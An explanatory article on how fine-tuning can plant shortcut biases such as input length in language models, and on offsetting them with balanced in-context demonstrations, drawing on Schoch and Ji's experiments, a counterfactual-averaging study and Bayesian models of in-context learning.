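# Correcting a fine-tuned model's biases with examples in the prompt

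## Biases learned in fine-tuning and examples placed in the prompt

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow task can learn a false rule along with the task. If most of the long texts in the training data carried the label False, the model may start to answer False whenever a text is long, regardless of its meaning. The usual remedy is to train the model again on better data. Another option, without further training, is to put a few correctly labelled examples in the prompt before the question, in the hope that they outweigh the rule. Whether they do depends a good deal on which examples are used, and it is easy to measure the result badly.

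### Changing the weights, changing the prompt

A language model stores everything it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers set during a first, very large round of training called pretraining. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on a narrower dataset. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They also warned that a model's potential to exploit accidental regularities in its training data grows as the model gets larger and the data gets narrower.

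Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices alongside them. Take one weight matrix W with k rows and d columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (k rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), with r much smaller than k or d, so that an input x produces

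y = Wx + BAx.

Only A and B change in training. With k = d = 4,096 and r = 8, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins exactly where pretraining left it. *BaLoRA* (2026) restates what happens after training: one adds BA to W and runs the model as usual. A bias learned through LoRA is therefore still a bias in the weights, and after the merge nothing separates the false rule from the rest of the model.

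A demonstration is an input and its label, placed in the prompt before the question the model has to answer. In-context learning is any change in the model's answers that demonstrations cause without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues usually gave their model, GPT-3, between 10 and 100 demonstrations, about as many as would fit in its prompt. Answering without demonstrations is called zero-shot. A model's prior is whatever it leans towards before it reads any demonstrations, and may come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

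### A shortcut based on length

Suppose the task is to read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true. For example, "A dog is asleep on the porch" followed by "An animal is resting" gets the label True. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 200 labeled pairs in which the short pairs happen to be mostly True and the long ones mostly False. The table gives invented counts for this biased dataset and for one without the bias.

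| Input length | Biased data: True | Biased data: False | Balanced data: True | Balanced data: False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Long | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |

A model that relies on length instead of meaning gets 180 of the 200 biased pairs right, so training does little to make it learn anything harder. On the balanced data, the same approach gets 100 right, which is no better than chance.

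In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) planted a length rule in models by fine-tuning and then tried to offset it with demonstrations. Length in the biased data is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists reliance on shortcuts among the main causes of failure on unfamiliar inputs. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task, and Schoch and Ji point out that length is legitimate evidence for detecting deception or identifying an author.

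One can put a number on the tie between a feature and a label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, borrow the principle that a legitimate feature should occur evenly across the labels, and compute

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of inputs that have the feature, p̂ is the share of those inputs that carry a given label, and p is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the label. For long inputs and the label False, the biased data give p̂ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and n = 100, so z = 0.4/0.05 = 8. The balanced data give z = 0.

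Real datasets for this kind of task had the same defect. For SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, paid workers read one sentence and wrote a second that followed from it (entailment), contradicted it, or did neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that neutral sentences tended to be long, with a median of 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed sentences had 7 or fewer. Some workers had apparently written entailed sentences just by deleting words from the first sentence. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the second sentence came from the first, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the rule that a sentence is entailed if all its words appear in the first sentence. In MultiNLI, a related dataset, the rule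 gave the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. It fails on a pair such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge".

### Label-balanced, feature-balanced and opposite demonstrations

Suppose we use sixteen demonstrations to correct a model that has learned the length rule (short means True, long means False). Every label in the sets below is correct, and the sets differ only in which pairs they contain.

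| Demonstration set | Short, True | Short, False | Long, True | Long, False | Examples that fit the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-balanced, shortcut intact | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 of 16 |
| Feature-balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Opposite | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 of 16 |

A set is label-balanced when every label appears equally often. All three rows are label-balanced, with eight Trues and eight Falses each. But every example in the top row repeats the model's bias, which someone who checked only the labels would miss.

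In feature-balanced demonstrations, the shortcut feature is unrelated to the label, but the labels themselves may be unbalanced. For example, if the short pairs and the long pairs each contain six Trues and two Falses, length doesn't predict the label, but the prompt has twelve Trues and only four Falses. Schoch and Ji note, citing earlier work, that models tend to favour the more common label in a prompt, so balancing both the feature and the labels is safer.

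Opposite demonstrations pair the shortcut with the labels in the reverse of the way the model learned. All sixteen contradict the old rule, but a model could explain them equally well by judging the meaning of the sentences or by deciding that short now means False and long means True. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) examined how GPT-3 models handle examples like these, in which two features predict the labels equally well. The models had clear preferences, such as for sentiment over punctuation, and strong preferences were hard to shift by rewording the prompt. A model's preference matters less with a feature-balanced set, because the length rule and its reverse each fail on eight of the sixteen examples, while meaning accounts for all of them.

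Gururangan and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered repairing the training data. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave that word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so a model could learn to treat it as a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. They suggested balancing such features across the labels instead.

Randomly sampled examples tend to reproduce any bias in the pool they are drawn from. Sixteen random draws from the biased data above give, on average, about seven short examples labeled True, seven long examples labeled False, and one each of the other two combinations. Sixteen draws from the balanced data average four of each combination. For this reason, Schoch and Ji say that random sampling "may be sufficient" if the dataset is balanced.

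A small random sample can be unbalanced even when the pool it comes from is balanced. Sixteen examples drawn from four equally likely cells split exactly four to a cell in only about 1.5% of draws. In RTE, one of the inference datasets that Schoch and Ji used, True and False inputs average 63 and 65 words across the validation set. Their random sets of two demonstrations averaged 60 words for True and 44 for False. With sixteen demonstrations, the averages were closer, at 67 and 63.

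### Measuring the bias

A bias can be measured by comparing a model's accuracy on test items where the shortcut gives the right answer with its accuracy on items where it gives the wrong one. Items of the second kind, such as a long pair labeled True, are called prior-conflicting examples. The further accuracy falls on these examples, compared with the other items, the more the model relies on the shortcut. The next table applies this measure to four imaginary models and 1,000 test items, in the same proportions as the biased training data.

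| How the model answers | Accuracy where the shortcut is right (900 items) | Accuracy where it is wrong (100 items) | Average accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By length alone | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100 |
| By a mixture of length and meaning | 95% | 45% | 90% | 50 |
| By meaning, with some mistakes | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| By guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model that only counts words gets a higher average accuracy than the model that understands the sentences, because the test set contains the same accidental pattern as the training set. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that all scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The models were nearly perfect where the word-overlap rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it gave the wrong one, even though guessing would give 50%. Later models have the same problem. Mertia, Bhutra and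 colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, report an image classifier with 81.18% accuracy overall but 38.71% on its worst group, the pictures in which both the background and an accompanying object point to the wrong class.

The gap can also make a correction look better than it is. A model that guesses has no gap, so a correction can appear to succeed by making the model worse. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found a case of this when they tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions about social groups. After they added a debiasing phrase to the prompt, the bias score on questions that gave too little information to answer fell from 3.00 to 0.15, close to the ideal of zero. But accuracy on questions that gave enough information fell from 77.30% to 17.12%, because the model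 now answered "Unknown" to 77% of them. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, likewise point out that a model guessing at random gets a perfect 50 on a widely used stereotype score, where 50 means no preference either way. They therefore also measured coherence, which is how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and found that it fell in seven of their ten models after debiasing.

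Showing that demonstrations have offset a bias requires accuracy on both the prior-conflicting examples and the rest, measured with and without the demonstrations. The evidence is convincing when accuracy rises on the prior-conflicting examples with little or no loss on the others. For length bias, Schoch and Ji split the test items more finely, sorting them into six bins from shortest to longest. They report accuracy for each label in each bin, so a length bias appears as a label's accuracy rising or falling with length.

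A more direct test changes only the shortcut. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) swapped a single gender word in questions about 16 diseases for which gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Depending on the disease, the models' answers changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases. They also counted separately the errors that a correction fixed and the correct answers that it made wrong. Prompting one model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of its errors but turned 47.5% of its correct answers into errors. The model became much less accurate overall because it had started with many more correct answers than errors.

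### Offsetting a bias and removing it

Demonstrations can offset a bias in the answers, but they don't change the model's weights, so the bias returns when someone asks the question zero-shot. This matters a great deal to someone who releases the model for other people to use, though perhaps not to someone who controls every prompt.

Parameter-level debiasing reduces a bias by changing the model's weights, usually through more training on corrected data. The improvement persists when the prompt changes, but it does not prove that the bias is gone. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used a probe to examine debiased versions of BERT, an early language model. The probe is a simple classifier that receives only the model's internal representation of a sentence pair and predicts whether every word of the second sentence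 also appears in the first. With an ordinary fine-tuned model, the probe was right 88.8% of the time, and the model itself was right on 38.9% of the items where word overlap is misleading. One debiasing method raised the model's accuracy on those items to 75.3% and the probe's accuracy to 93.6%. The debiased model relied much less on word overlap in its answers, but information about word overlap was easier to extract from its representations.

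## A length bias planted by fine-tuning and offset with sixteen examples

Schoch and Ji presented their study of length bias in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They first found that demonstrations alone can give a model a length bias. They then reasoned from this that a prompt might also undo a length bias created by fine-tuning. Earlier research on in-context learning had mostly ignored length, and some of it had used demonstrations about as long as the test inputs, which would hide any effect of length.

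### Planting the bias

Schoch and Ji used seven datasets, each with two labels. The task in RTE, WNLI and HANS is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In SST-2, it is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in MRPC and the English part of PAWS-X whether two sentences mean the same thing. HANS and PAWS-X were deliberately made difficult by pairing sentences that share most of their words, whichever label is right.

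To plant a length bias, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a model on 200 training examples, made up of the longest examples of one label and the shortest of the other. They also did this with the labels swapped. They chose biased demonstrations the same way, taking the eight longest examples of one label and the eight shortest of the other. As a baseline, they repeated the experiments with randomly sampled examples.

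The table gives the average number of words per demonstration for each kind of set of sixteen, rounded from the figures in the paper's appendix. The appendix lists SST-2's positive and negative labels as True and False.

| Dataset | Short True / long False | Long True / short False | Random True / False |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 15 / 175 | 359 / 16 | 45 / 48 |
| RTE | 20 / 217 | 187 / 20 | 67 / 63 |
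| WNLI | 20 / 82 | 85 / 20 | 41 / 35 |
| HANS | 13 / 27 | 27 / 15 | 20 / 21 |
| SST-2 | 10 / 60 | 60 / 10 | 19 / 18 |
| MRPC | 35 / 86 | 80 / 34 | 59 / 63 |
| PAWS-X | 28 / 84 | 86 / 28 | 58 / 54 |

These counts include the fixed wording of the prompt, such as "True or False?", so the texts are shorter than the counts suggest, but the differences between labels are unaffected. In the biased HANS sets, examples with the short label average 13 or 15 words, depending on which label it is, and those with the long label average 27, so a model could separate them by length alone. Schoch and Ji describe this selection as a worst case. It is less extreme for fine-tuning on WNLI, which has only 635 training examples. The 200 selected are almost a third of the dataset, so many have to come from nearer the middle of the length range.

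They tested the models on each dataset's validation items and measured accuracy by label in each of the six length bins. Splitting the results by label is essential because a model that followed the length rule perfectly would average 50% over the two labels in every bin, the same as guessing. It would get every short True item right and every short False item wrong, and the reverse for long items. Each result is the mean of four trials.

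### Demonstrations alone can teach a length bias

Schoch and Ji first tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. They gave each model sixteen demonstrations from the two ends of the length range, without fine-tuning. On HANS and PAWS-X, accuracy fell on test items whose length differed from that of the demonstrations with the same label. If all the True demonstrations were short, for example, the models did worse on long items labelled True. Fine-tuning on 200 examples chosen in the same way had a similar effect.

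Each of those sets had correct, balanced labels but still made the models worse at part of the task. Carelessly chosen demonstrations can therefore add a bias instead of offsetting one.

Schoch and Ji then varied three things, starting with the number of demonstrations. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B with 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32. A length bias generally began to appear at around eight demonstrations and usually grew stronger with more. This happened even though the larger sets were less extreme, with each added example coming from slightly further inside the length range. In PAWS-X, the gap between the two labels' average lengths shrank from 59 words with two demonstrations to 54 with thirty-two. In QNLI, with the True examples long, it shrank from 431 words to 260. Schoch and Ji conclude that the number of examples is a key factor. More demonstrations usually help a model with its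 task, but adding them for accuracy makes it more important to balance their lengths across labels.

Next they reduced the gap in length. They still used sixteen demonstrations, but sampled them from the longest 25%, 50% or 75% of one label's examples and the shortest 25%, 50% or 75% of the other's, instead of taking the most extreme ones. (The paper prints these shares as 0.25% to 0.75%, but the average lengths in its appendix fit only the larger figures.) The bias weakened as the gap shrank, but it did not disappear. At 75% on HANS, the two labels differed by only 1.6 or 2.3 words on average, depending on which label had the longer examples, though the paper's text rounds this up to about three.

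The average difference of two words understates how well length predicts the label in these sets. Suppose the two labels have the same range of lengths. If the False examples come from the longest 75% and the True examples from the shortest 75%, no True comes from the longest quarter and no False from the shortest, so every demonstration in those two quarters fits the rule "short means True". Overall, the rule fits two thirds of the demonstrations, or about eleven of the sixteen, compared with eight in a feature-balanced set.

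The last factor was model size, which Schoch and Ji tested with four OPT models of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion weights. All four could pick up a length bias, but the bias did not consistently increase or decrease with size, and the amount depended on the combination of model and dataset. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), had found that the larger the model, the more readily it adopted a shortcut from the prompt. That study planted shortcut triggers in the prompt, such as particular words or symbols, so the two results do not directly conflict.

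In *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey published seven months after the NAACL conference, Schoch and Ji (2025) cite both papers as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to shortcuts. Their own experiment doesn't support that, and four models from one family, none larger than 6.7 billion weights, are weak evidence for any conclusion about size.

### Random examples offset the bias and opposite examples reverse it

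In the second stage, Schoch and Ji put sixteen demonstrations in the prompt for the Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B models they had fine-tuned on biased data. They either sampled the demonstrations randomly from the dataset or chose them from the two ends of the length range to oppose the bias. In the second case, a model fine-tuned on short True examples and long False ones saw long True examples and short False ones. The following table shows the results for such a model.

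| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy on True items as length increases | Accuracy on False items as length increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Rises |
| Sixteen random | Little trend | Little trend |
| Sixteen opposite | Rises | Falls |

The random demonstrations counteracted the bias, and Schoch and Ji write that the model had in effect unlearned it. The weights had not changed, so "offset" is more accurate. With the opposite demonstrations, the models followed the length rule in the prompt "regardless of how it contradicted what was seen during finetuning". This overcorrected the bias, and the errors moved from long True and short False examples to short True and long False ones.

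The first-stage results make the overshoot less surprising. Models typically start to pick up a length rule at eight demonstrations, and here there were sixteen, with nearly the largest length gap the datasets allow. On HANS, the opposite set for a model trained on short True examples averages 27 words for True and 15 for False. In probabilistic terms, the evidence for the new rule was stronger than the prior for the old one.

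Schoch and Ji tested only the strongest form of counter-bias, a set in which none of the sixteen examples fit the old rule. A milder set, with four or five examples that fit, might cancel the bias exactly. But the right number would depend on how firmly the model had learned the rule, which varies with the model, the dataset and the amount of fine-tuning. Someone would have to measure the bias, adjust the mixture to match, and repeat both steps after every change to the model. A feature-balanced set, in which eight examples fit the rule, needs no such tuning, and it doesn't push the model the other way if the planted bias is weaker than expected.

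Balanced demonstrations also work when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Building an opposite set requires knowing that the model relies on length and in which direction. A random sample from a clean dataset is roughly balanced for length and most other irrelevant features, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Why random sampling was enough here

Random sampling succeeded because the datasets were already close to balanced in length. In the HANS validation set, True and False inputs average 20.5 and 21.0 words, and in PAWS-X both average 58.6. Schoch and Ji created the bias by picking 200 unusual examples from a dataset, then drew the corrective demonstrations from the whole of it. Random sampling would usually work less well for a developer whose model has picked up a length bias by accident. The bias probably came from the only labelled data they have, and a random sample of those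 data would repeat it.

Even with a balanced source, a single random set can be heavily skewed. Suppose each of sixteen randomly drawn demonstrations has an even chance of fitting the rule "short means True". Then the rule fits at least eleven of them in about 10.5% of draws, and the reverse rule does so equally often. Eleven of sixteen is roughly the pattern in the weakest condition above, where demonstrations still produced a length bias. By this estimate, about one random set in five has a length pattern strong enough to matter, in one direction or the other. Averaging over four trials smooths this out in a chart but doesn't help someone who uses one set of demonstrations for every question. Choosing four examples of each combination of label and length takes a few minutes and avoids the problem, if one knows to check length.

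It is less clear how the balanced demonstrations affect the model. Half of them contradict the length rule, so they may make the model rely on it less. Schoch and Ji suggest another possibility, that the model had already learned the task in pretraining and the demonstrations bring that knowledge back into use. They say this needs further study.

Their results also fit a third explanation, that adding sixteen examples made the prompt so unlike the fine-tuning data that the models stopped applying the planted rule. If so, any demonstrations might switch the rule off, and their balance would matter only because unbalanced ones teach a new rule. In the second stage, the fine-tuned models did behave much as the original models had in the first. Random demonstrations left little length bias, and demonstrations from the two ends produced a bias matching the prompt. One could test this explanation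 by giving the same demonstrations to a fine-tuned model and to the original and comparing the size of the bias. If the planted rule were still active in the fine-tuned model, it should weaken the effect of demonstrations with the opposite bias. Schoch and Ji don't report this comparison.

Some evidence from a different kind of bias suggests that counter-evidence in the prompt may have to look like the training data to have the intended effect. A forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, describes models fine-tuned to adopt a persona when a certain tag is present. The models identified with the persona 60% of the time. The figure fell to 0% when examples that contradicted the persona carried the tag, but rose to 72% when similar examples came without it. However, the experiment involved personas instead of labels, and the tag made the bias conditional in a way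 that a length rule is not.

### How much weight the result can bear

Schoch and Ji present the debiasing results as bar charts, with no summary statistic such as the accuracy lost on long Trues after fine-tuning or the share of it that the demonstrations restored. The charts separate the results by label and length, which is the right comparison, and a large change in the pattern is meaningful without a number. But "counteract" could mean anything from a partial correction to a complete one. The main text discusses only Llama 3 8B on HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI. The appendix contains charts without commentary for the other datasets, for GPT-Neo, and for biases planted in the other direction, and Schoch and Ji don't say where the correction worked less well.

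The three datasets in the main text also differ greatly in how informative they are. HANS has 30,000 validation items, or about 2,500 for each label in each bin, so chance alone moves an accuracy by only about one percentage point. PAWS-X has 2,000 items, or about 167 per label and bin, which gives a typical error of up to four points. WNLI has only 71 items, or about six per label and bin, so a single item changes the accuracy by 17 points. Running four trials doesn't solve this, because every trial uses the same 71 items. The evidence for the correction therefore comes mainly from HANS and PAWS-X.

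Four trials are also few for averaging out the effect of demonstration order, which can be very large. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which seven demonstrations pushed a small model towards the wrong answer. One corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the question, and had no effect when it came first. With eight Trues and eight Falses, the chance that four random orders all end with the same label is one in eight. If that happened, accuracy would rise on that label and fall on the other, but for short and long items alike. A length bias is a change in accuracy across the length bins, so order is more likely to make the measured size of the bias less precise than to create the bias.

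The planted bias may also have been fairly shallow, since it came from only 200 examples, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands or more. Sixteen demonstrations that offset the effect of 200 examples may not offset the effect of 20,000. However, the length gap was as wide as possible, which should have made the rule easy to learn. It is hard to say whether the small number of examples or the wide gap matters more.

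All the models had at most 8 billion weights, because Schoch and Ji ran each experiment on a single graphics processor. They believed the results would scale to larger models, but had no evidence for this. Llama 3 8B was already a small model when they used it, and the strongest models of late 2026 are very different from it.

Schoch and Ji also present demonstrations as a way to avoid costly updates to a model's weights, but they don't compare the two methods. They could have fine-tuned the biased models again on 200 balanced examples and compared the results with those from the sixteen demonstrations. The closest comparison in the paper is a set of appendix charts for models fine-tuned on random examples from the start, which they use only as a baseline.

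Little work has followed up on this result. In their November 2025 survey, Schoch and Ji cite only their own paper for using demonstrations against length biases from fine-tuning. They list input length among the open questions and write that its effect on in-context learning is "not currently well-understood". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the NAACL paper, but it concerns the length of the labels a model chooses between, not of the inputs.

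### A similar experiment with scores

A study from October 2026 includes numerical scores and a comparison with training on balanced data, both of which the length experiments lack. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in six models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights. To correct them, they made edited copies of each question in which only the shortcut differed, and averaged the model's answers over the copies, rather than using demonstrations. Like demonstrations, this method doesn't change the models' weights.

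The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this, so most test items were prior-conflicting examples.

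An example shows why averaging helps. If 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women, then by Matton and colleagues' analysis, a model that has learned this pattern perfectly multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for a man and divides them by 19 for a woman. A woman whose work history alone implies a 70% chance that she is an attorney therefore gets 11%, while a man whose history implies 30% gets 89%. If the model instead scores each biography twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, her scores are 98% and 11%, which average 54%, and his are 89% and 2%, which average 46%. The averages put the two in the right order, though both are closer to 50% than they should be.

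Matton and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to rank negative items above positive ones. The table shows averages over the six models. In the fine-tuned rows, training covered only the label, not the question text.

| | Mathematics solutions | Occupations |
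|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No fine-tuning, answers averaged over edited copies | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuned on biased data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned on biased data, answers averaged over edited copies | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

On occupations, biased fine-tuning halved the score, and averaging over edited copies raised it to the level of balanced training. On mathematics, the original models already deferred to the user's opinion so strongly that they scored 0.113, and the biased data made this only slightly worse. Averaging helped a great deal but fell short of balanced training. But when Matton and colleagues trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the labels, their correction scored 0.725 on mathematics, compared with 0.688 for balanced training.

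They also tried two standard calibration methods, which adjust for a model's general preference for one label, but neither changed the fine-tuned models' scores. A shortcut pushes some answers up and others down, so shifting all of them by the same amount can't remove it. Label-balanced demonstrations that leave the shortcut intact have a similar weakness.

Editing requires knowing the shortcut and being able to change it without changing anything else. That is easy when the shortcut is a sentence of opinion and manageable when it is gender, which Matton and colleagues had another language model rewrite. Length would be harder, because any text added to double the length must be irrelevant to the label. Random demonstrations avoid this difficulty but, unlike editing, require correctly labelled examples from a balanced source.

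The occupation scores also fit Schoch and Ji's suggestion that a biased model may still be able to do the task. With edited copies, the original models reached 0.792 and the models fine-tuned on biased data reached 0.945. So the biased training had taught the models a good deal about telling attorneys from paralegals, as much as balanced training did by this measure, but their reliance on gender had hidden it. If length biases work the same way, demonstrations only have to stop a fine-tuned model from relying on length, not teach it the task again.

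## How many examples it takes to outweigh what a model has learned

Sixteen demonstrations offset the length bias that Schoch and Ji deliberately introduced, but their experiment doesn't show how to predict the number another model would need. A widely used theory of in-context learning provides a way to predict it. The theory treats the model as if it were choosing among possible rules for the task, and it treats each demonstration as evidence for some rules over others. Bayes' theorem then determines how far a set of demonstrations should shift the choice.

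### Prior odds and evidence

Call the true rule T (judge by meaning) and the length rule L. If the demonstrations d₁ to dₙ are independent pieces of evidence, then

log [P(T | d₁…dₙ) / P(L | d₁…dₙ)] = log [P(T) / P(L)] + Σ log [P(dᵢ | T) / P(dᵢ | L)].

The left-hand side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model favours the true rule over the length rule after processing the demonstrations. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, the same measure before any demonstrations. Fine-tuning on biased data makes this term negative. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one demonstration, calculated as the log of the ratio of the label's probability under the true rule to its probability under the length rule. If both rules give the label the same probability, the term is 0 and the odds don't change.

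Suppose, using invented numbers, that after fine-tuning the model favours the length rule over the true rule by 1,000 to 1, and that under either rule an input gets the label the rule predicts 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time. A long pair labelled True then has a probability of 0.9 under the true rule and 0.1 under the length rule, so each such demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the true rule by 9. Three demonstrations multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which is too little to overcome the prior. Four multiply them by 6,561, which is enough.

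| Demonstrations on which the rules disagree | Evidence for the true rule | Odds of the true rule against the length rule | Probability of the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 1 to 12 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 729 | 1 to 1.4 | 42% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 6.6 to 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 to 1 | 98% |

Most of the change comes with the third and fourth demonstrations. Someone who tried one or two would see almost no effect and might give up on the method just before it started to work.

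Only demonstrations on which the rules disagree count towards the four. About half the demonstrations in a feature-balanced set count, so the model needs about eight. In a random sample from the biased training data described earlier, only one in ten counts, so the model would need about forty. A label-balanced set in which every example fits the length rule never changes the odds, no matter how many examples it contains.

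The number of examples needed grows slowly with the strength of the prior. Raising the prior odds from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1 raises it only from four to seven. It is more sensitive to the probability each rule assigns to its predicted label. If that probability were only 60%, each example on which the rules disagree would favour the true rule by just 1.5:1, and outweighing a prior of 1,000:1 would take eighteen examples.

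### A third rule that fits the opposite demonstrations

Opposite demonstrations fit the true rule and the reversed length rule, under which long means True, equally well. Sixteen of them multiply the odds of the true rule over the original length rule by 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion, but don't change the odds between the true rule and the reversed rule. If those two started out equally likely, the model still gives them equal weight, so it does no better than guessing on short True pairs and long False pairs, where the two rules predict different labels.

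Sixteen feature-balanced demonstrations include eight that contradict one length rule and eight that contradict the other, so the odds of the true rule over each length rule grow by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. The overshoot that Schoch and Ji observed with opposite demonstrations would be expected if the reversed rule started out more likely than the true one.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove a general version of this condition. They assume that the demonstrations give evidence, on average, for the right task over every other task the model has learned. With enough demonstrations, the model's error is then at most

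C·e^(−rn) + ε,

where n is the number of demonstrations. C includes the prior and doesn't grow with n, r is the rate at which evidence accumulates, and ε allows for the model not being an ideal reasoner. The rate depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell apart from the right one. Opposite demonstrations can't distinguish the true rule from the reversed rule at all, so the assumption fails and adding more of them doesn't help.

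When two rules fit the examples equally well, the model's prior determines which one it uses. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found a preference for simple rules. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on random sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce any sequence of the first kind exactly, but given such a sequence, the networks used only the last symbol. Similarly, when GPT-4 was given examples with strings of bits that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", it consistently copied the first bit. Comparing lengths is simpler than judging what a sentence implies, so this preference would favour the reversed length rule.

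A model's training also affects which rule it follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* describes a test in which sixteen demonstrations fitted two rules, one based on entailment and the other on sentence length. On test items where the rules gave different answers, the original GPT-3 followed length 52.3% of the time, while a version trained to follow instructions did so 27.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that instruction training may have exposed the second model to similar tasks.

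The same study suggests that real demonstrations carry much less evidence than those in the worked example. The researchers replaced eight of the sixteen demonstrations with examples that only the intended rule could explain. At 9 to 1 each, these eight would have favoured the intended rule by 43 million to 1, enough to settle the matter. But when the intended rule was the dataset's real task, the original GPT-3 followed it on only 52.4% of the test items, up from 39.5%, and the instruction-trained version on 68.5%, up from 59.1%. Both results fall far short of what those odds would predict, although they are averages over several tasks and rival features, and the tests date from January 2023.

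### Separating the prior from knowledge of the task

A model that answers wrongly might have a strong prior for the wrong rule, or it might have become worse at the task itself. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that separates the two, and revised the paper in 2025. It gives the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer after n demonstrations:

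p(n) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)).

The terms ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and of its rivals. P₊ is the probability of one correct example under the demonstrated task, as the model has learned it, and P₋ is the probability of the same example under the rivals. K is the efficiency of in-context learning, or how much one demonstration counts. Arora and colleagues added K because demonstrations differ in how informative they are, and because a model reads each one as many tokens rather than as a single piece of evidence.

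In the worked example, ρ₋ is 1,000 times ρ₊, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.1 and K is 1. On a question where the rules disagree, the formula gives the right label a probability of 10% with no demonstrations, 44% after three and 79% after four. If K falls to 0.5, the model needs twice as many demonstrations to reach the same probability.

With enough demonstrations, the probability of the right label approaches P₊, here 90%, but can't exceed it. A bad prior only increases the number of demonstrations needed, while a fall in P₊ lowers the maximum probability. Suppose that fine-tuning reduced P₊ to 0.6 and left P₋ at 0.1. Each disagreement would favour the true rule by 6 to 1, and four would still outweigh the prior, because 6⁴ is 1,296. But even after a thousand demonstrations, the right label would have a probability of only 60%. Accuracy that levels off early, as it does for some models given flipped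 labels, may be a sign that P₊ has fallen.

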